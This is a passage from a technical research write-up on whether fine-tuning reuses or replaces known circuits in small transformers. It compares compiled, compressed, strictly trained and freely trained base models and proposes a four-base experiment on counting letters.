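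How much of a circuit fine-tuning appears to replace also depends on the size of the parts compared. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons in base models with those in their instruction-tuned versions. Only 8.5% to 29% are the same, although both sets are concentrated in similar layers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the circuit.

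That conclusion is too strong, because neuron circuits can differ this much even when the model doesn't change. Li and Subramani compared circuits for different examples of the same task in the same model. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. With one search method, the median was 88.6% for whole components but 3.9% for neurons. The two studies measure overlap differently, but low overlap between neurons isn't enough to establish replacement.

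Comparisons of internal activity also give mixed results. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the cosine similarity between activity before and after training was above 0.96 for raw activity but as low as 0.557 for the features extracted from it.

Comparing two training methods with the same measure avoids some of these problems. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much of the base model's circuit remains after training on a new task. At its best performance on that task, reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than ordinary fine-tuning on examples. A claim about whether fine-tuning reuses a circuit therefore needs to specify the kind of training.

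### Swapping parts between models

Researchers can test more directly what training has changed by moving parts from one version of a model into another. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of the heads that make models follow misleading hints from the base model into a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model still followed hints about as often as before, so those weights don't explain the difference between the two models.

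They then studied two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made both follow hints more. They gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved each version's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. The training seems to have changed how strongly the models use an existing circuit, partly by changing attention in earlier layers.

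In the first controls, swapping some random sets of layers in one model had just as large an effect, but those sets included a layer with one of the circuit's main heads. Gupta and colleagues reran the controls without such layers, and all 20 random sets for each model moved the response by less than 30% of the difference.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap between two circuits, because the swaps change the model's behaviour. The evidence covers only one circuit, mostly in multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues note that the training may also have changed other parts of the models.

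## Give the base model more natural weights and keep the program known

Several methods produce base models that fall between compiled and freely trained ones. Most make the weights more natural but leave researchers somewhat less certain about which program the model implements.

Switching to another compiler doesn't help much. The compiler Shaw and colleagues used, described in *ALTA* (2024), can produce weights in only a small part of the space of possible weights, and training would be unlikely to end up there.

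### Rotate the residual stream

The cheapest change is to rotate the residual stream. If x is the stream at one position, written as a row of numbers, and R is a random rotation matrix, the new model stores xR instead. The researcher adjusts every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it:

W_read becomes Rᵀ · W_read

W_write becomes W_write · R

A layer then computes xR · Rᵀ · W_read. This equals x · W_read because R · Rᵀ is the identity, so each layer gets the same numbers as before.

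Rotation keeps the program known, since anyone who keeps R can undo it and read every variable exactly, but it makes the weights only slightly more natural. It preserves angles, so variables stored at right angles stay that way and there is still no superposition. The attention scores are unchanged, so the heads are just as saturated, and the weights in idle layers are still zero. The MLP neurons also keep their clearly defined roles. Rotating them would change what the model computes, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

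Rotation is therefore mainly useful as a control for the pruning test. It can also reveal mistakes in the code. If the researcher rotated the initial noise too, a rotated run that doesn't match the original under plain SGD must contain an error.

### Compress the compiled model

To get superposition, Lindner and colleagues forced a compiled model's variables to share dimensions. They used a single matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the original width of the residual stream and d is a smaller one. The compressed model multiplies each layer's output by W before adding it to the stream, and multiplies the stream by Wᵀ before a layer reads it. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, with the loss

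L = L_out + Σ_i ‖h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x)‖²

Here L_out compares the final outputs of the two models on an input x, and h_i and ĥ_i are the outputs of layer i before and after compression. The sum is meant to keep the intermediate steps the same.

This method shrank the model that finds the fraction of x's from 14 dimensions to 6. At eight dimensions, the learned matrix dropped the codes for the letters that the task doesn't need. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones this way. Variables that carry the same information, such as the code for the letter "x" and the flag computed from it, shared part of the space.

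Compression would complicate a fine-tuning study if it discarded the identities of letters the original task doesn't need. A model that counts a's only has to tell "a" from everything else, so compression might remove the difference between "b" and "c". The compressed model would then have to relearn that difference to count b's, while the uncompressed model would not. Before fine-tuning, the researcher should check that a probe can still identify every letter.

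Compression can also change the program's encodings. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting model, it stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's was only about 0.8. The difference came from how the two models encode each letter's target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to use a single number.

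The compressed model still sorts by working out target positions, so most of the program survived. But the compiler's labels no longer describe it exactly. If a researcher fine-tuned this model and then swapped the dimensions that used to hold the one-hot code, the test might fail and look like evidence of replacement, even though the change happened before fine-tuning. Giving the layer outputs more weight in the loss probably wouldn't prevent this, since Lindner and colleagues found similar results with other weightings. It's safer to run the interchange interventions on the compressed model first. If they fail, the researcher can find the new encoding or discard the model.

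Before fine-tuning, the researcher should also multiply W into the neighbouring matrices to get an ordinary transformer with a narrower residual stream. If W stayed separate, one update to it would change how every layer reads from and writes to that stream.

Some of the artificial weights remain even after compression. Gupta and colleagues, who built the InterpBench collection of models, point out that the parts of a Tracr model that are all zeros stay all zeros. The attention scores still come from the same frozen matrices with their factor of 100, so the heads probably stay saturated.

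### Train a new model to follow the program

Interchange intervention training avoids hand-written weights. It trains a new transformer from random weights, using gradient descent to make it behave like the compiled one, including when someone swaps values inside both.

In the earlier example, swapping the count from "b a b c b" into "c a b a a" changes the compiled model's answer from 3 to 1. The trainer makes the same swap at the output of the matching MLP in the new model and penalizes any answer other than 1. A model that stored the count somewhere else would still answer 3 and have a high loss.

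Written out, the loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss( swap(H, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

H is the compiled model and N is the new one. V is a part of the compiled model, and Π(V) is the matching part of the new one. The term swap(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on the base input b when V is set to the value it takes on the source input s. The sum is over pairs of inputs.

This loss never tests the parts of the new model that have no counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit part outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra parts cancel, so the answer is right, even after any swap of the circuit part, and the loss is zero. But the extra parts both still carry information about the input to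 the output.

Hidden computation like this could seriously mislead a researcher studying fine-tuning. A small change to one of the extra parts would alter the model's answers, and the researcher might think fine-tuning had built a new circuit.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which turns the method into strict interchange intervention training:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, swap(N, b, s, U) )

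U is a part outside the circuit, so swapping it should leave the output at y_b, the right answer for the base input. In the example, if x is 2 on the base input and 5 on the source input, swapping the part that outputs x changes the answer from 8 to 11, and the new loss penalizes this change. A third loss trains the model to answer correctly when nothing is swapped.

The strict loss makes it more certain that the model runs the known program. Parts outside the circuit often affected the answers of models trained without it, but had almost no effect in models trained with it. However, the strict loss also makes the model less natural, because it penalizes backup copies of circuits, which ordinarily trained models seem to have. A strictly trained model therefore can't be used to test whether backups would protect an old circuit during fine-tuning.

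### InterpBench's models as starting points

InterpBench contains 86 models that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They trained the 16 main models until, on inputs held back from training, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for swaps inside the circuit and no swap outside the circuit changed the answer.

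One of the later models counts the letter "a", so it is well suited to repeating the experiments of Jain and colleagues. It scores 100% on the first measure and 99.94% on the second. Another model replaces each number in a list with the count of smaller numbers in that list, which is also the first step of the ranking program.

These weights are much closer to those of ordinary trained models, but the researcher knows less about them than about compiled weights. The training matched whole attention heads and MLPs, so the researcher knows which MLP produces the count but not which directions in its output represent it. A head's function might depend on the positions it attends to, the values it reads there, or both. To follow the count more precisely, the researcher would have to search for a direction, as Lu and colleagues did in their trained model.

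The scores also apply only to inputs like the training data. The model isn't guaranteed to follow the program on other inputs, and fine-tuning on correlated strings might well expose it to them.

Parts outside the circuit can still be active. The strict loss lets them add a constant to the output, and later layers can come to depend on it. In the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting a single unused part to zero could change every answer, while replacing its activity with its average changed none. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of every unused part with its average at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%.

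Pruning these models could therefore cause damage unrelated to fine-tuning, which is another reason to reset weights instead of setting them to zero.

Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. If the gradients are small only because the models make no mistakes, they should grow when the models are given a new task. If saturated attention is the cause, fine-tuning would face the same obstacle as in a compiled model. Checking the gradients on the new task before training would show which explanation is right.

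Despite the high scores, making more of these models has proved difficult. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the same training to 30 more programs from the TracrBench collection. They reloaded each trained model and checked whether it behaved like its program on new inputs. Of the 30, 21 failed this check, one didn't compile within the time limit, and the other eight passed. These programs may have been harder than average, since InterpBench had already used 59 from the same collection. Still, a researcher can't assume that strict training will work for a given program.

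Tan and colleagues also found less variety in the original collection than its size suggests. They left out 48 models whose circuits were the same as those of eight others, and one whose released version was defective. Many of the tasks apply one function to every number in a list, such as doubling it or checking whether it is prime, so it isn't surprising that their circuits match.

On the other hand, this kind of training can produce many base models from one program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used it to make 100 variants of each of six programs. The variants had different shapes and weights, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Fine-tuning many variants of one program would help separate the effect of the program from the effect of a particular set of weights.

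Gupta and Tan both used these models to test methods for finding circuits. It is unclear whether anyone has fine-tuned one on a new task.

### Train several circuits into one model

InterpBench's single-task models have too few features for superposition. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to change this in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. They used strict training to put several hand-designed circuits into one transformer, where the circuits used separate attention heads but shared an MLP.

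They hoped this would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do, but they didn't get to test whether it had. If the MLP has enough neurons, each circuit could use its own, so sharing the MLP doesn't guarantee that the circuits share neurons. The researcher would have to measure the overlap, or make the MLP narrow enough to force it.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also improved the strict loss. Gupta and colleagues originally swapped one unused part at a time, so two unused heads could compensate for each other, because one stayed intact while the other was swapped. The improved loss swaps each unused part with a probability of 50%, so all of them are sometimes swapped together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 models they added later.

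A model with several circuits could also use task tokens, which would remove the conflict between counting a's and counting b's.

### Put a program into a pretrained model

A pretrained language model already has natural weights and a great many features, so another approach is to add a known program to it. *Tracr-Injection* does this with GPT-2-large. The method first compiles a program with Tracr, using causal attention, and then fine-tunes the language model so that a linear map can turn its residual stream into that of the compiled model. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

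L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE measures errors on the task. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary web text have moved from those of the original model. L_ALG ties the model to the program:

L_ALG = (1/k) · Σ_i (1 − cos(m_i, c_i))

Here c_i is the compiled model's residual stream after layer i, m_i is the language model's stream after the same layer, mapped to the compiled model's dimensions, and k is the number of layers in the compiled model.

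This loss makes the program's variables readable, but the model could still compute its output without them. So during training, the method also changes the stream after the last matched layer. It keeps the part in the program's subspace and replaces the rest with the corresponding part from another example. Then only the program's variables carry reliable information about the current input, so the later layers have to use them.

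The language model reached 99.9% accuracy on checking brackets, 95.0% on adding two numbers and 99.2% on counting x's. The original GPT-2-large scored 0.1% or less on each task. Learning the tasks hardly worsened the model's predictions on unrelated text. Ordinary fine-tuning without the program did slightly better on all three tasks, at 99.7% or more, so the program wasn't needed to reach this accuracy.

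A model that really ran the program should also cope with unfamiliar inputs, and here the results were mixed:

| Task | Test inputs | With the program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | an additional kind of bracket | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting x's | only x's | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting x's | three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
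| Counting x's | "z" in place of "y" | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Addition | carrying across several digits | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | decimals | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The compiled programs themselves can't handle some of these tests, so not every failure counts against the method. But a program that counts x's should handle a string made up only of x's. The language model got only 21.9% of these strings right, so it did not learn the general program.

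The evidence from inside the model is also limited. Adding noise to the program's subspace harmed accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model uses the variables stored there. However, training forced information through that subspace after the last matched layer. Earlier layers might compute the variables in some other way and write the results where the loss requires them.

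This is a serious weakness for a study of reuse. If the language model learned to count y's after fine-tuning, a researcher could test whether the answer still passed through the old count's directions. But the researcher couldn't tell whether the original steps had survived, because nobody knows whether the model ever used them. The bracket checker would make a better base than the counter, since its behaviour at least matches its program on unfamiliar strings.

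The circuits that Sah wrote into pretrained models have the opposite strengths. Sah widened the residual stream and put the arithmetic circuit in the added dimensions, which the model's existing weight matrices do not connect to the original ones in either direction. For IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite model, the circuit needed 1,140 extra dimensions. Sah showed that clearing existing dimensions instead, without retraining, would destroy information because the model already uses all of them.

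The researcher then knows the circuit exactly, and the rest of the model is natural. But the circuit is as artificial as anything Tracr produces, and storing it separately would protect it in the same way. Such a model could help answer the narrower question of whether fine-tuning uses a known circuit when the model also has thousands of learned features to draw on.

*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a related compiler that writes a trained network, rather than a program, into layers added to a language model. The added weights are therefore learned, but there is no source code to compare them with.

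### Recover the program from a trained model

A researcher can instead start with a freely trained transformer, which already has natural weights, and try to recover its program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* does this for small transformers built like GPT-2. Its translation from model to program is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. But the program handles every path through the residual stream separately, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

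The method shortens it by training a gate for each part and closing as many gates as possible without changing the model's predictions. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to positions with the same letter". The result counts as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position that counted in training.

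The method often gave short, readable programs for models that also worked on strings longer than those in their training data. One program found the most common symbol by counting each one, and another checked brackets by counting. For models that failed on longer strings, the method didn't find a simple program.

A base model chosen this way has completely natural weights, but its program may give the wrong output for about one input in ten. The model is also unusual, because only models with simple, general mechanisms pass the test. Their circuits may respond to fine-tuning differently from more complex ones.

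Decompiling the model again after fine-tuning could fail because the new mechanism is too tangled or because the linear replacement for layer normalisation no longer works. A failure would therefore not show that fine-tuning had replaced the program.

Other researchers have trained a neural network to do the translation. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a method for generating random RASP programs and compiling each one to produce training pairs of programs and weights. A decompiler trained only on Tracr's exact weights may fail once fine-tuning has changed them. The program generator could be more useful here. It picks operations about as often as they appear in hand-written programs and checks that the data types fit, so it could supply hundreds of base models, compared with the two that Jain and colleagues had.

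Large language models can now translate some neural networks directly into code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two of them independently did this for a network that plays the video game Breakout, and the resulting Python code chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But another language model had written that network's weights, so the network was a compiled program to begin with, and a fine-tuned transformer would be a harder test.

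### Run one pair of tasks on four bases

None of these methods gives natural weights and complete certainty together. A researcher can instead run the same experiment on several kinds of base model and see where the verdict changes. The following design uses the task pair that Jain and colleagues studied most closely, with counting a's as the original task and counting b's as the new one. The four base models are:

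| Base model | How to make it | What is known about the count of a's before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | run Tracr on the counting program | its exact dimensions |
| Compressed | train a compression matrix for the compiled model | its directions, if the encoding hasn't changed |
| Strictly trained | train a new model to follow the compiled one under swaps | which MLP produces it |
| Freely trained | train a new model on correct answers only | nothing, and there may be no such variable |

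All four models should use the same alphabet, string length and answer position, and the same number of layers and heads. This is possible, because Gupta and colleagues trained some strict and ordinary models in exactly the shape of the Tracr model. The compressed model has to be narrower, because the smaller width forces its variables to overlap.

Only the compiled model is sure to represent "b" and "c" differently, since the other three learn from a task that never requires telling them apart. For the strictly and freely trained models, the researcher can give each letter a random vector that training can't change. For the compressed model, the loss can include a term for how well the original letter codes can be recovered. A probe for each letter should then succeed in all four models before fine-tuning begins.

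The researcher also needs to make a twin for each base model in the same way, but from the program for counting b's. The twins provide the baseline for relearning speed.

With uncorrelated and fully correlated data, four learning rates and five seeds, the main experiment has 4 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 160 runs. For the trained bases, each seed should start from a separately trained model. The compute required is modest. Compressing a model took Lindner and colleagues one to four hours on two processor cores, and strict training usually took Gupta and colleagues one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

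The researcher should again compare the models at equal accuracy on the new task. The main test should be an interchange intervention on the old count. In the strictly trained model, the researcher would swap the output of the MLP that produced the count. In the freely trained model, they would search for a direction that encodes the count before fine-tuning and test the same direction afterwards. If the search finds nothing, they can still check whether the shortcut appears in the model's answers, but not whether an old circuit survived.

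If the old count survives in the compiled model but not in the compressed one, the most likely reason would be overlapping storage, because the two models have the same layers and differ mainly in how they share the stream. If the count survives in both but not in the strictly trained model, the cause is harder to identify, since strict training changes the attention scores, the idle parts and the lookup tables at once. Compiling another base with a scaling factor of 10 instead of 100 would test the effect of saturated attention separately.

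A difference between the strictly and freely trained models would suggest that the cause is something the strict losses impose, such as the choice of program or the lack of backups. If the result were the same for all four models, the artificial weights would probably matter little for this pair of tasks. The ranking program would still have to be tested separately, because its sort broke at learning rates that left the counter's attention on the a's.
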